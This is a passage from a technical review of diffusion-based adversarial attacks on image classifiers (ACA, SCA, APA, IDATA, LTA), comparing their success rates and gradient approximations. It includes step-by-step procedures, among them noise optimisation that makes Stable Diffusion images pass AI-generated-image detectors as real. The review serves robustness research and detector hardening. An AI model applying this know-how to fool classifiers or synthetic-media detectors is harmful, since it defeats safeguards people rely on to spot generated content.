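In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) inverted photographs all the way to noise despite these risks. Earlier unrestricted attacks mostly changed one kind of content, such as colour or texture, which their designers had picked in advance. In the new method, ACA, the search determines which kinds of content change. In one example, it changed both the colour of the sky and the texture of a hot-air balloon.

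ACA uses a captioning model, BLIP-2, to write the prompt. The attacker inverts the photograph through all 50 DDIM steps, then applies null-text inversion because ACA generates its pictures with a guidance scale of 7.5. Reconstruction alone added few classification errors, with ten classifiers mislabelling an average of 7.4% of the reconstructed photographs, compared with 6.8% of the originals.

The search then adds a shift $\delta$ to the fully noised latent and updates it for ten rounds:

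$$m_k=m_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert_1},\qquad \delta_k=\mathrm{clip}_{\pm0.1}\bigl(\delta_{k-1}+0.04\,\mathrm{sign}(m_k)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the true label, minus a small penalty for distance from the original. ACA approximates the gradient because backpropagating through 50 steps takes too much memory. The momentum $m_k$ is a running sum that keeps the search from reversing whenever the gradient changes sign. Suppose the normalised gradients for one latent value are in the ratio 3, 2 and −1 over three rounds. The sums are then in the ratio 3, 5 and 4. All three are positive, so the value moves up each round, and its total shift grows to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.10, the maximum the budget allows.

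Chen, Li and colleagues tested ACA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Depending on which of four surrogates it used, ACA fooled the other nine classifiers 54.4% to 59.5% of the time on average. The best earlier unrestricted attack in each comparison reached 36.2% to 41.9%, so the gain was 14 to 23 points. The abstract's upper figure of 50.4 points comes from a comparison with ADef, an attack that slightly warps the picture and reached 9.1%.

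ACA's gain over Natural Color Fool depends on the type of network. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA did no better on MobileNet-v2 (69.3% versus 71.2%) but much better on the transformer Swin-B (51.9% versus 19.8%). Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that changes that keep an image looking natural affect every kind of network, and that the diffusion model's self-attention makes it somewhat like a transformer.

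Another possible explanation is that some of ACA's pictures no longer clearly show the original object. That would lower all classifiers' accuracy about equally, and ACA's success rates in this test are fairly even, from 52% to 69%, while Natural Color Fool's range from 20% to 71%. The researchers acknowledge that the subject sometimes changes and suspect that BLIP-2's captions describe those photographs poorly.

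Their image-quality scores cannot rule this out. ACA's pictures averaged 5.54 on NIMA, a network trained to predict people's aesthetic ratings, while the untouched photographs averaged 5.15. NIMA rates a picture without comparing it to the original, so an attractive picture of something else would also score well.

### Storing the noise that leads back to the photograph

*SCA* tries to preserve the subject with a more exact inversion and a fuller description. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, show an ACA picture that has lost a person who was sitting in a sled. (The first author is Zihao Pan; Yi Pan led the work on IDATA.)

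SCA returns to the DDPM sampler, whose randomness normally rules out inversion. To get around this, it works out which noise each step would have needed and stores it:

1. Make a noisy copy $x_t$ of the photograph at every noise level, using the usual mixing formula but drawing independent noise for each copy.
2. For each denoising step, compute the mean $\mu_t$ that the model predicts, then solve for the noise that would take the sampler to the next copy, $z_t=(x_{t-1}-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
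3. Run the sampler from $x_T$ with the stored $z_t$ in place of fresh noise.

The pixel from the earlier example has a clean value of 0.2 and a noisy value of 0.92. If the independent noise at the next level is −0.5, the next copy has the value $0.8\times0.2-0.6\times0.5=-0.14$. The DDPM step's mean and standard deviation are both about 0.50, so the stored noise is $(-0.14-0.50)/0.50=-1.28$. Replaying the step with that noise gives −0.14 again. The result is exact even if the network's prediction is poor, because the stored noise offsets the prediction's error.

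The attack changes only $x_T$, while the stored noise keeps steering the sampler toward the photograph. The random sampler also preserves less of the attacker's change. If the attacker raises the pixel from 0.92 to 1.02 and the clean-image estimate stays the same, 0.042 of that 0.10 increase remains after a DDPM step, compared with 0.075 after a DDIM step. The change therefore lasts mainly where it alters the model's estimate of the picture.

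For the prompt, SCA uses a detailed description of the picture by LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that can interpret images. A faster solver cuts the process to between 10 and 20 steps. In the SCA tests, SCA took 9.85 seconds per picture, compared with 125 for ACA, and its LPIPS score was 0.136, compared with 0.597 for ACA. But on SSIM, which compares local structure and is 1 for identical images, SCA scored 0.82, while the older attack cAdv scored 0.99.

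Zihao Pan and colleagues also report a higher average success rate for SCA than for ACA, but only SCA's averages include the surrogate, which is easy to fool. When the surrogate is ResNet-50 and is left out of both averages, SCA succeeds 59.3% of the time and ACA 59.5%. SCA's pictures stay much closer to the originals, so this similar success rate is evidence against the idea that ACA transfers mainly by damaging the subject.

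The two attacks' success rates are surprisingly close, though, given that the attacks use different inversions, captions and gradient estimates. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the rates differ by less than one point on eight of the nine other classifiers. An independent rerun would make the result more convincing.

### Fitting the model to the photograph first

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ACA, observed that preserving a picture and fooling a classifier are conflicting goals. If one search pursues both, the easiest way to fool the classifier may be to spoil the picture. Their method, APA, therefore separates the goals into two stages (*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*).

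The first stage fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the one photograph by training a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, with the usual noise-prediction loss. The original weights stay fixed. Afterwards the model tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed latent. Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned a diffusion model on each photograph, but they used that model to define which images count as similar.

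The second stage inverts the photograph with DDIM and searches with momentum, much as ACA does. It also adds the surrogate's gradient during the last ten denoising steps. At those steps the surrogate classifies a blend of the photograph's latent $z_0$ and the clean-image estimate $\hat z_0$:

$$z_{\text{in}}=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0+\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\bigr)\,\hat z_0.$$

At $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$, the blend is 80% photograph, and at $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$ only 10%. The surrogate therefore gets a fairly clean picture even when the estimate is still blurry. Finally, APA averages the search gradient over many variants of the picture, so the attack depends less on the surrogate's output for one exact image. To make each variant, APA mixes the final image with an intermediate estimate, then randomly changes the size, padding and brightness.

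ACA, SCA and APA can share a table because their papers use the same photographs and the same ten classifiers. The success rates are percentages and exclude the surrogate. APA has two versions, one that uses an approximate gradient, as ACA does, and one that uses the full gradient.

| Surrogate | Best earlier attack in ACA's tests | ACA | SCA | APA, approximate gradient | APA, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
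| MobileViT-S | 40.9 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 77.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 72.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B | 36.2 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 66.2 | 74.8 |

APA is the strongest of the three attacks, and its pictures are closer to the originals than ACA's. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the LPIPS distance was 0.37 for ACA and 0.25 and 0.23 for the two versions of APA. Another version, which changes the prompt's embedding instead of the latent, reached 62.1% success with an LPIPS distance of 0.09.

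The comparison with ACA is slightly uneven because APA has a latent budget of 0.4, compared with ACA's 0.1. Ten rounds of 0.04 cannot exceed 0.4, so APA's budget has no effect, while ACA's search can reach its limit in three rounds.

In an ablation with ResNet-50, APA with only the LoRA and the basic search fooled the other classifiers 48.3% of the time, 11 points less than ACA, even though it could move the latent four times as far. Fitting the model to the photograph therefore seems to make the attack harder, as one would expect if it holds the content in place. Adding guidance during denoising raised the rate by 6.6 points, averaging over variants raised it by 14.1, and using both raised it by 27.0, more than making up the difference from ACA.

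The result on one defense suggests that visible changes account for part of ACA's success. Against an adversarially trained transformer, ACA succeeded 51.1% of the time and APA with the full gradient 42.1%. APA was ahead on the other eleven defenses that Jiang and colleagues tested. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes, so ACA's larger ones may have given it the advantage there.

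Jiang and colleagues also tested whether two stages are better than one. For the one-stage version, they replaced the LoRA with a penalty on the distance from the original latent, applied during the attack. A heavier penalty kept more of the picture's structure but lowered the success rate, and the two-stage version balanced the two better. This shows that the LoRA works better than a simple penalty, but not that the order of the stages matters, because the one-stage version also removed the fine-tuning. A cleaner test would have kept the LoRA and trained it during the attack.

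### An inversion that can be undone exactly

IDATA, from August 2026, makes each diffusion step exactly reversible, unlike ordinary DDIM inversion. Following an earlier method called EDICT, it carries two copies of the latent, $x$ and $y$, and predicts each one's noise from the other. In denoising, one step computes

$$u=a\,x_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t),\qquad v=a\,y_t+b\,\epsilon_\theta(u),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the constants of the DDIM step. The method then mixes $u$ and $v$ slightly, by weighted averages that are easy to undo, so that the two copies stay close.

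For the step in the earlier example, $a$ is 1.333 and $b$ is −0.467. Both copies start at 0.92, where the network predicts noise of 1.0. This gives $u=0.76$, as in an ordinary DDIM step. At 0.76 the network predicts 0.95, which gives $v=0.783$. Inverting the step means running the network on 0.76 again, which gives the same 0.95, and solving for $y_t=0.92$. The prediction at that value is again 1.0, which gives $x_t=0.92$, the starting value, whereas ordinary inversion gave 0.90.

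The main benefit of a reversible sampler is lower memory use, because it can recompute the intermediate latents that backpropagation needs instead of storing them. *End to End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, 2023) had already used EDICT this way to optimise initial noise for ordinary image generation.

In the IDATA ablation, exact inversion did little to preserve the picture. It cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB, but LPIPS only fell from 0.162 to 0.159 and average success rose from 67.1% to 67.3%. The LPIPS gain may be small partly because Yi Pan and colleagues used a guidance scale of 0 for inversion and 1 for denoising. The noise predictions then differ between the two directions, so denoising would not reproduce the photograph exactly even without an attack.

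Limiting the attack to the smooth part of the latent did more to preserve the picture. IDATA splits the latent into 2 by 2 blocks and changes only the average of each block, so the differences between its four values stay the same. This reduced LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143, or to 0.138 with the reversible steps, but also lowered success by two or three points. The search's loss also includes an LPIPS term, which directly penalises visible differences.

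For four surrogates, IDATA's average success on the other classifiers was only 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than ACA's, but its LPIPS was about 0.13, compared with 0.38 for ACA. Like the SCA results, this suggests that an attack can transfer as well as ACA while changing the image much less. IDATA also held up better against purification. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, DiffPure lowered IDATA's success on that model by 6.8 points and ACA's by 15.8.

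Yi Pan and colleagues also tested photographs of birds and cars, but left ACA out of that comparison. IDATA beat the best competing attack on these photographs by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The bird results need the same caution as those for recolouring attacks, because a smooth change of colour might turn one species into another, and LPIPS would not reveal that.

The IDATA tests include neither SCA nor APA, so IDATA can only be compared with them indirectly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the APA and IDATA papers both compare their attacks with ACA on MobileNet-v2, Inception v3, ViT-B and Swin-B. APA with the full gradient beat ACA by 24 points on average, and IDATA beat it by 3. APA therefore appears much stronger, but IDATA has the lower LPIPS (0.13 compared with 0.23).

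These figures are rough because the two papers' set-ups differ, although both use the standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception v3 mislabels 4.8% of the unaltered photographs in the APA paper and 19.5% in the IDATA paper. ACA's LPIPS score is 0.597 in the SCA tests but between 0.37 and 0.39 in the other two papers, so SCA's improvement over ACA may look larger than it would elsewhere.

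### Is the denoising necessary?

All these attacks pass the altered latent through a diffusion model before decoding it. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) dropped that step in *Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA), which uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. LTA encodes the photograph, changes the clean latent for 150 rounds to raise the surrogate's loss, and decodes the result. In each round it averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, and every tenth round it slightly blurs the change to the latent.

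LTA transfers very well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled the other eight classifiers 88.7% of the time, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack and 82.2% for BFA, the best pixel attack on average. (The published averages are a little higher because they include the surrogate.) Encoding and decoding the images without the search caused errors only 10.2% of the time, so the search accounts for nearly all of the effect. After purification with DiffPure, LTA still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack. An attack can therefore transfer well and resist purification without denoising.

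However, LTA's pictures are worse than DiffAttack's. LTA's LPIPS was 0.235 and its FID 97, compared with 0.124 and 49 for DiffAttack. Shaar and colleagues also showed eight people one image at a time and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 19% of LTA's pictures to be original, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's and 91.5% of the real photographs. Eight people is a small sample, but the difference is large and agrees with the automatic measures.

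LTA has a nominal pixel budget of 16/255, but it penalises larger changes instead of clipping them, and the penalty is too weak to enforce the budget. A picture within the budget would have a PSNR, a measure of average pixel error, of at least 24.0 decibels, but LTA's pictures average 22.3.

In the same tests, passing a photograph through the autoencoder without any attack gave an LPIPS of 0.118, almost as much as DiffAttack's 0.124. If this holds in other set-ups, the scores of about 0.13 for SCA and IDATA may come mostly from the autoencoder. LPIPS would then be a poor measure of how visible the attack's own changes are.

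In ablations of LTA and IDATA, smoother changes made the pictures look better but lowered the attacks' success. Blurring LTA's latent changes more strongly lowered average success from 97.8% to 82.3%, and restricting IDATA to the smooth part of the latent lowered its success too. These results suggest that smoothness is not the reason the attacks transfer well, although Shaar and colleagues give that explanation for LTA and Yi Pan and colleagues give it for IDATA. Smoothness could still help indirectly, by letting an attacker make larger changes before people notice.

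DiffAttack is the only diffusion attack in the LTA comparison, and its search could change the latent much less than LTA's. LTA's optimiser can move a latent value by up to about 0.1 per round, or 15 over 150 rounds, while DiffAttack's can move one by up to about 0.3 over its 30 rounds. DiffAttack also did worse in this comparison than in other tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled MobileNet-v2 51.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% in the IDATA paper.

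The results therefore don't show whether DiffAttack's pictures look more natural because of denoising or because the attack changes them less. LTA's variants show the same trade-off. The one with the lowest LPIPS, 0.203, succeeded 81.9% of the time, but its LPIPS was still well above DiffAttack's 0.124. A fair test would run the same search with and without the denoising steps and compare success rates at equal LPIPS.

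## How is a gradient carried back through many denoising steps?

To improve the initial noise by gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how a small change in that noise affects the classifier's output. The classifier's own gradient covers only the finished image. The rest of the calculation runs through the diffusion network once for every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so attacks differ in how much of it they do.

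### One Jacobian per step

Collecting terms in the deterministic DDIM step gives

$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),$$

with $a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$ and $b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Its Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value:

$$J_t=a_t\,I+b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

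If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the finished latent $x_0$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_T}\mathcal{L}=J_T^{\top}J_{T-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\,g.$$

Software never builds these matrices, each of which would have 268 million entries for a latent of 16,384 values. It multiplies $g$ by the Jacobian of one network layer at a time, from the last denoising step back to the first. Each multiplication uses the layer's activations, the values it computed during sampling. Because the calculation starts from the last step, the software must keep the activations of every step until sampling ends. If one step's activations take 2 GB, 30 steps take 60 GB, not counting the decoder and the classifier. Classifier-free guidance roughly doubles the total because it makes two noise predictions per step.

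A product of many Jacobians can also become very large or very small. If every Jacobian scaled the gradient by a factor of 1.2, 30 steps would multiply it by 237, while a factor of 0.8 would shrink it to about a thousandth. When Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a diffusion model's weights in *You Only Look One Step*, the gradient's size rose sharply with the number of steps it passed through.

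### Exact gradients in less memory

The simplest remedy is to use fewer steps. DiffAttack stores everything needed for backpropagation but denoises for only 5 steps, which would take 10 GB in the example. The gradient is exact because the same 5 steps produce the final picture. The drawback is that the attacker has to use a shallower inversion or a coarser sampler. Running 30 steps and backpropagating through only the last 5 would give the gradient for a latent partway through sampling instead of the initial noise.

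Checkpointing keeps all 30 steps in the gradient calculation but recomputes activations instead of storing them. The attacker first runs the sampler, saving only the latent at each step. The attacker then reruns the last step from its saved latent, this time keeping the activations, multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian, and deletes the activations. This is repeated for each earlier step, back to the initial noise. At two bytes per value, 30 latents take about 1 MB, so peak memory is still about 2 GB. Checkpointing adds nearly one forward pass per step and gives the same gradient as storing all the activations, apart from rounding.

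Segment-wise backpropagation recomputes and backpropagates through several steps at a time. With six-step segments, peak memory is 12 GB, six times what single steps need. The attacker can keep the last segment's activations from the first run and recompute 24 steps instead of 29, which is a small saving for the extra memory. Longer segments make sense when the saved states are large, but a diffusion latent is tiny compared with the network's activations. *DIA*, an attack that spoils DDIM inversion instead of fooling a classifier, goes through its chain one step at a time, using cloned latents.

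Invertible samplers, such as IDATA's and the one in Wallace's earlier method, DOODL, recompute even the latents instead of storing them. This has little advantage over checkpointing, because storing the latents takes only about 1 MB. These samplers also keep two coupled copies of the latent, which doubles the number of network passes. Checkpointing might have saved IDATA about as much memory as its reversible steps did.

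*AdjointDPM* (2023) treats sampling as a differential equation, $dx/dt=u(x,t)$. The gradient $\lambda_t$ of the loss with respect to $x_t$ then follows an equation of its own,

$$\frac{d\lambda_t}{dt}=-\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda_t,$$

which a numerical solver can run from the finished picture back to the noise while it recomputes $x_t$. This needs the activations of only one network evaluation at a time. The recomputed path can differ slightly from the original, so the gradient contains a numerical error that shrinks with finer steps. *AdjointDPM* reduces the work by rewriting both equations in a form that solvers can handle with larger steps.

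### Leaving most of the network out

ACA's skip gradient replaces the entire chain with a constant. Chen, Li and colleagues treat the noise in the mixing formula as fixed, so the derivative of $x_0$ with respect to $x_T$ is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, or about 14.58 for Stable Diffusion. The DDIM formula gives the same number if one drops every $b_t$ term, because the remaining factors cancel in pairs:

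$$a_T\,a_{T-1}\cdots a_1=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}{\bar\alpha_T}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{T-2}}{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}.$$

The skip gradient is therefore what the exact gradient would be if the network's predictions did not depend on its input. The size of the constant doesn't matter, because ACA's search uses only signs. In effect, ACA moves each value of the noise in the direction the classifier's gradient would move the corresponding value of the finished latent. AdvDiff uses the same idea to update the initial noise.

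Another approximation goes through the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$. If $\hat g$ is the loss gradient on that estimate, the gradient for the current latent is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(I-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\hat g.$$

This includes one network Jacobian but leaves out how the later steps respond to the change. The classifier is also given an estimate instead of the finished picture. According to Dou and colleagues, the estimate's blurriness can make a classifier's gradients unstable, so the guidance strength needs careful tuning.

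Dou and colleagues' own method runs the sampler to the end and uses the classifier's gradient on the finished picture, but it backpropagates through the network at only one step. For the initial noise, this is the first step, and the result is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\,J_T^{\top}\,g.$$

The paper's formula omits the constant in front, but its code includes that constant because the code still differentiates the sampler's fixed coefficients. The gradient's direction is the same either way.

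The table compares memory use and network passes for a 30-step sampler with 2 GB of activations per step. It counts passes without classifier-free guidance and leaves out the decoder and the classifier.

| Method | Activations held at once | Forward passes | Backward passes | Error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 60 GB | 30 | 30 | None |
| Use only 5 steps | 10 GB | 5 | 5 | None for the 5-step sampler |
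| Checkpoint every step | 2 GB | 59 | 30 | None |
| Segments of six steps | 12 GB | 54 | 30 | None |
| Invertible sampler with two copies | 2 GB | 120 | 60 | Rounding |
| Adjoint equation | 2 GB | About 60 | About 30 | Solver error |
| Skip gradient | None | 30 | 0 | Ignores the network |
| Clean-image estimate at every step | 2 GB | 30 | 30 | Ignores later steps and uses a blurry picture |
| One-step shortcut | 2 GB | 30 | 1 | Ignores the network at 29 steps |

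### How far off are the approximations?

A simple example shows what the missing Jacobians do. Suppose the values in a latent are independent of one another and average zero. A coarse value, such as the brightness of a large area, has a standard deviation of 1, and a fine-detail value has a standard deviation of 0.1. For a value with standard deviation $s$, the ideal noise prediction is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;x_t}{\bar\alpha_t s^2+1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

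Let $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ be the cosine of an angle that shrinks by 2.87 degrees per step, so that it rises from $1/14.58$ to 1 over 30 steps. In the first step, $a_T$ is 1.727 and $b_T$ is −0.730. For the coarse value, the derivative of the prediction is 0.998, so the step multiplies a small change by $1.727-0.730\times0.998=0.999$. The network's response almost exactly offsets the growth from $a_T$. After 30 steps, a change of 0.1 in the noise becomes a change of 0.096 in the finished latent. The skip gradient ignores the network's response and predicts a change of 1.458.

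The next table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the classifier's gradient. For the clean-image estimate, it uses the first denoising step.

| Gradient | Coarse value | Fine-detail value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Skip gradient | 14.58 | 14.58 |
| One-step shortcut | 8.43 | 8.40 |
| Clean-image estimate | 0.069 | 0.0007 |

All the factors are positive, so every method would move both values in a useful direction, provided the classifier's gradient has the same sign on the estimate as on the finished picture. An attack that uses only signs, as ACA does, would take the same step with any of the four methods. But the exact gradient shows that the noise affects the coarse value about twelve times as much as the fine detail. The skip gradient and the shortcut don't capture this difference, and the clean-image estimate exaggerates it.

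The shortcut is almost a multiple of the skip gradient here because, at the noisiest step, the best prediction of the noise is close to the noisy latent. The two could differ more in a real model, where the values are not independent. Changing the noise in one place may move an edge somewhere else, so the exact gradient links each part of the picture to many parts of the noise. The skip gradient contains none of these links, and the shortcut contains only those from the first step. Dou and colleagues did not compare the two in tests.

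Dou and colleagues justify the shortcut with parallel denoising, which starts from a guess for all the latents and updates them together until they stop changing. The finished latent then equals the initial noise plus the sum of the changes from all steps. The shortcut differentiates one round of updates and treats the intermediate latents as fixed. They prove that the error is at most $\lambda^2\rho/(1-\lambda)$, where $\rho$ bounds the size of the loss gradient and $\lambda$ is the factor by which a round of updates shrinks differences. The bound is $0.011\rho$ when $\lambda=0.1$, but it rises to $8.1\rho$ when $\lambda=0.9$, which is too large to be useful.

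The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is below 1. This assumption fails for the update as written, because the update copies the initial noise unchanged and a difference in the noise therefore does not shrink. A proof that treats the noise separately might avoid this problem. Dou and colleagues also argue that $\lambda$ is small because parallel denoising converges in a few rounds, but this is only indirect evidence. The main support for the shortcut is therefore experimental.

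### The shortcut against ResNet-50

For the attack experiment, Dou and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 13 random ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels and with 30 sampling steps each. They removed the pictures that ResNet-50 already mislabelled, which left 1,179. They then ran 30 steps of gradient descent on the initial noise with a learning rate of 0.1, and allowed no value to change by more than 0.1 in total, which is fairly small because the initial noise has a standard deviation of 1. The two comparison methods, AdjointDPM and DOODL, backpropagate through all the sampling steps.

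| Gradient | Success rate (%) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step shortcut | 96.3 | 0.023 | 58.2 |
| *AdjointDPM* | 52.5 | 0.098 | 85.3 |
| DOODL | 51.6 | 0.084 | 70.4 |

This is strong evidence that an attack can succeed without most of the denoising chain. ResNet-50 classified every picture correctly before the attack, so the attack caused all the errors. The LPIPS of 0.023 means the pictures barely changed, so their true labels probably didn't change either.

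It is much weaker evidence that full backpropagation is a bad way to attack. Dou and colleagues conclude that the full methods fail to carry the classifier's information back to the noise, perhaps because the gradients explode. But neither comparison method is ordinary backpropagation with checkpointing, and each uses its own solver or sampler. In APA, Jiang and colleagues backpropagated through 10 steps with checkpointing and fooled ResNet-50 99.7% of the time. APA had a larger latent budget and extra guidance, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an attack using a fuller gradient can succeed more than 50% of the time.

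The learning rate may be part of the explanation. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps when the gradient is larger, so one rate may not suit three methods whose gradients differ in size. The full methods changed the pictures more and still succeeded less often, which suggests that their steps were too large or erratic rather than too small. In another test, which raised pictures' predicted aesthetic scores, the three methods scored similarly, with 9.13 for the shortcut, 9.02 for DOODL and 8.96 for *AdjointDPM*. For that test, Dou and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, and started from a less noisy latent. But the shortcut's lead remained in a test of text-guided editing that also used Adam, so step size probably isn't the whole explanation.

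The shortcut's savings in time and memory are clearer. On a latent diffusion model, computing one gradient took 1.91 seconds and 10.3 GB with the shortcut, compared with 17.1 seconds and 15.9 GB for *AdjointDPM* and 27.2 seconds and 18.6 GB for DOODL. Memory falls less than time because all three methods avoid storing the whole chain.

### Why a rough gradient can work, and when it fails

For a small step, the loss changes in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient, so any direction within 90 degrees of the true gradient helps. If the cosine is 0.3, each step achieves 30% of what the best step of the same length would, and the attacker can make up the difference with more steps. After each update, the attacker generates the actual picture and computes a new classifier gradient on it, so errors in the approximation can waste steps but can't cause a picture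 the classifier gets right to be counted as a success.

A rougher gradient may work better than a more exact one if its direction stays useful over an update of realistic size. The exact gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and the output of a sampler with many denoising steps can curve sharply as its input changes.

Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient on the same attack, APA, using skip gradient in APA-SG and gradient checkpointing in APA-GC. Against the surrogate, APA-SG and APA-GC had success rates of 99.6% and 99.7% for ResNet-50, and 99.2% and 98.4% for ViT-B, which left little room for a difference to show. Against the other classifiers, APA-GC's average success rate was 8.6 to 14.9 percentage points higher, depending on the surrogate. Gradient checkpointing seems to help by pushing images further past the decision boundary or toward errors that more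 classifiers share.

But the comparison also changes the number of denoising steps, from 50 in APA-SG to 10 in APA-GC, to save time. The surrogate's guidance in the last 10 steps therefore covers a fifth of APA-SG's schedule and all of APA-GC's, and this difference may explain some of the gain. Jiang and colleagues also found that APA-GC got worse with more than 10 steps, which they attributed to a bias from overly deep gradient chains. Checkpointing itself adds no such bias. The decline could come from unstable gradients or from guidance covering a smaller share of the steps. Running both versions with the same number of steps would separate these effects.

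SCA provides a clearer case of a rough gradient understating an attack. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the skip gradient fooled it only 59.6% of the time and averaged 23.5% on four other classifiers. When Zihao Pan and colleagues estimated the sampler's response instead, the rates rose to 89.0% and 56.7%. Their estimator shifts the noise slightly in a random direction $\delta_n$, runs the sampler again, and measures how far the picture moves along the classifier's gradient. With $D$ for the sampler and decoder together and $g_D$ for the classifier's gradient on the picture, the average over $N$ directions is

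$$\nabla_{x_T}\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(g_D^{\top}\,[D(x_T+\sigma\delta_n)-D(x_T)]\bigr)\,\delta_n.$$

This avoids storing the sampler's activations, but each direction needs a full sampling run. For a 30-step sampler, ten directions would take 330 forward passes. The estimate has almost no systematic error when $\sigma$ is small, but it is very noisy. With 100 directions in a latent of 16,384 values, its cosine similarity with the true gradient would typically be about 0.08. The settings listed in *SCA* don't include $N$, so it is hard to tell why the estimator worked so well. Chen, Cheng and colleagues avoid the long chain by estimating a separate gradient from queries at each denoising step.

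Zihao Pan and colleagues suspect that the skip gradient performed poorly in SCA because their sampler takes so few steps and uses a different kind of inversion. The skip gradient also ignores the effect of SCA's stored noise. Whatever the cause, an evaluation that used only the skip gradient would have made ViT-B look much more robust than it was. The risk of overestimating robustness is probably greatest when the attacker has few updates, a tight limit on the change or one particular target label, because poorly aimed steps then hurt the attack more. If a classifier withstands a skip-gradient attack, evaluators should test it with a more accurate gradient before calling it robust.

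### Changing only the initial noise

An attacker with the resources to backpropagate through every denoising step can keep the prompt and the diffusion model fixed and search for initial noise that produces a misclassified image. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) did this to detectors of AI-generated images in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They suspected that such detectors learn patterns tied to the initial noise of their training images instead of more general signs of a generator. Their two detectors, a ResNet-50 and a linear classifier on top of CLIP, were trained on real photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4.

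The attack used the same Stable Diffusion model with its weights frozen. For a prompt such as "photo of a goldfish", it worked as follows:

1. Draw random initial noise and generate a picture in 35 steps.
2. Round the pixel values as if saving the picture to a file, resize it, and run the detector.
3. Stop if the detector gives a probability below 0.5 that the picture is fake.
4. Otherwise, backpropagate through the detector, the decoder and all the denoising steps, change the noise slightly, and generate the picture again, for at most 100 rounds.

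Even this attack uses an approximation. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so Zhou and colleagues round the image in the forward pass and ignore the rounding in the backward pass.

The attack sets no limit on how far the noise may move, but moving it cannot change a picture's true label. Every picture still comes from Stable Diffusion, so a detector that accepts one as real is wrong. The pictures also continued to match their prompts. The average CLIP score, which measures that match, was 28.1 before the attack and 28.2 after it.

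Zhou and colleagues found successful noise for all 1,000 prompts they tried, often within about ten updates, but they kept trying new random starting points until they had six successes per prompt. Individual attempts succeeded less often. In a test that generated pictures of a cat, 164 of 200 starting points succeeded within 50 updates, and in a test on 100 ImageNet labels, the attack fooled the CLIP detector 75% of the time. The first result may matter more to an attacker who can draw new noise, but the other two better describe how easily the search succeeds from a given start.

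Adding 6,000 of these pictures to the training data and fine-tuning with a LoRA made the CLIP detector harder to fool. The attack's success rate in the 100-label test fell from 75% to 25%, and the average number of updates rose from 44 to 161, so that test must have allowed more than 100 rounds. The detector's average accuracy across eight image generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%, while training on ordinary pixel attacks raised it to 83.5% at most. This supports the suspicion that the original detector relied on patterns tied to the noise, and it shows that training on pictures made by changing the noise can improve a detector in ways that training on pixel attacks does not.

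## Can prompts, embeddings or editing instructions make an image adversarial?

A text-to-image model needs a prompt as well as initial noise, so an attacker can leave the noise alone and work through the text or the features that it influences. The attacker can change four different things:

- The words. The attacker looks for an ordinary phrase, such as "in thick evening fog", that leads to a misclassified picture. Attacks on face recognition use phrases that describe makeup.
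- The embedding, which is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the model. The attacker adjusts the numbers directly, with gradients or by querying the victim, and the result usually matches no real word.
- The way an editing model applies an instruction to a photograph. The instruction stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts where and how strongly it takes effect.
- Semantic attributes, such as age or fur colour, in the deepest features of the diffusion network.

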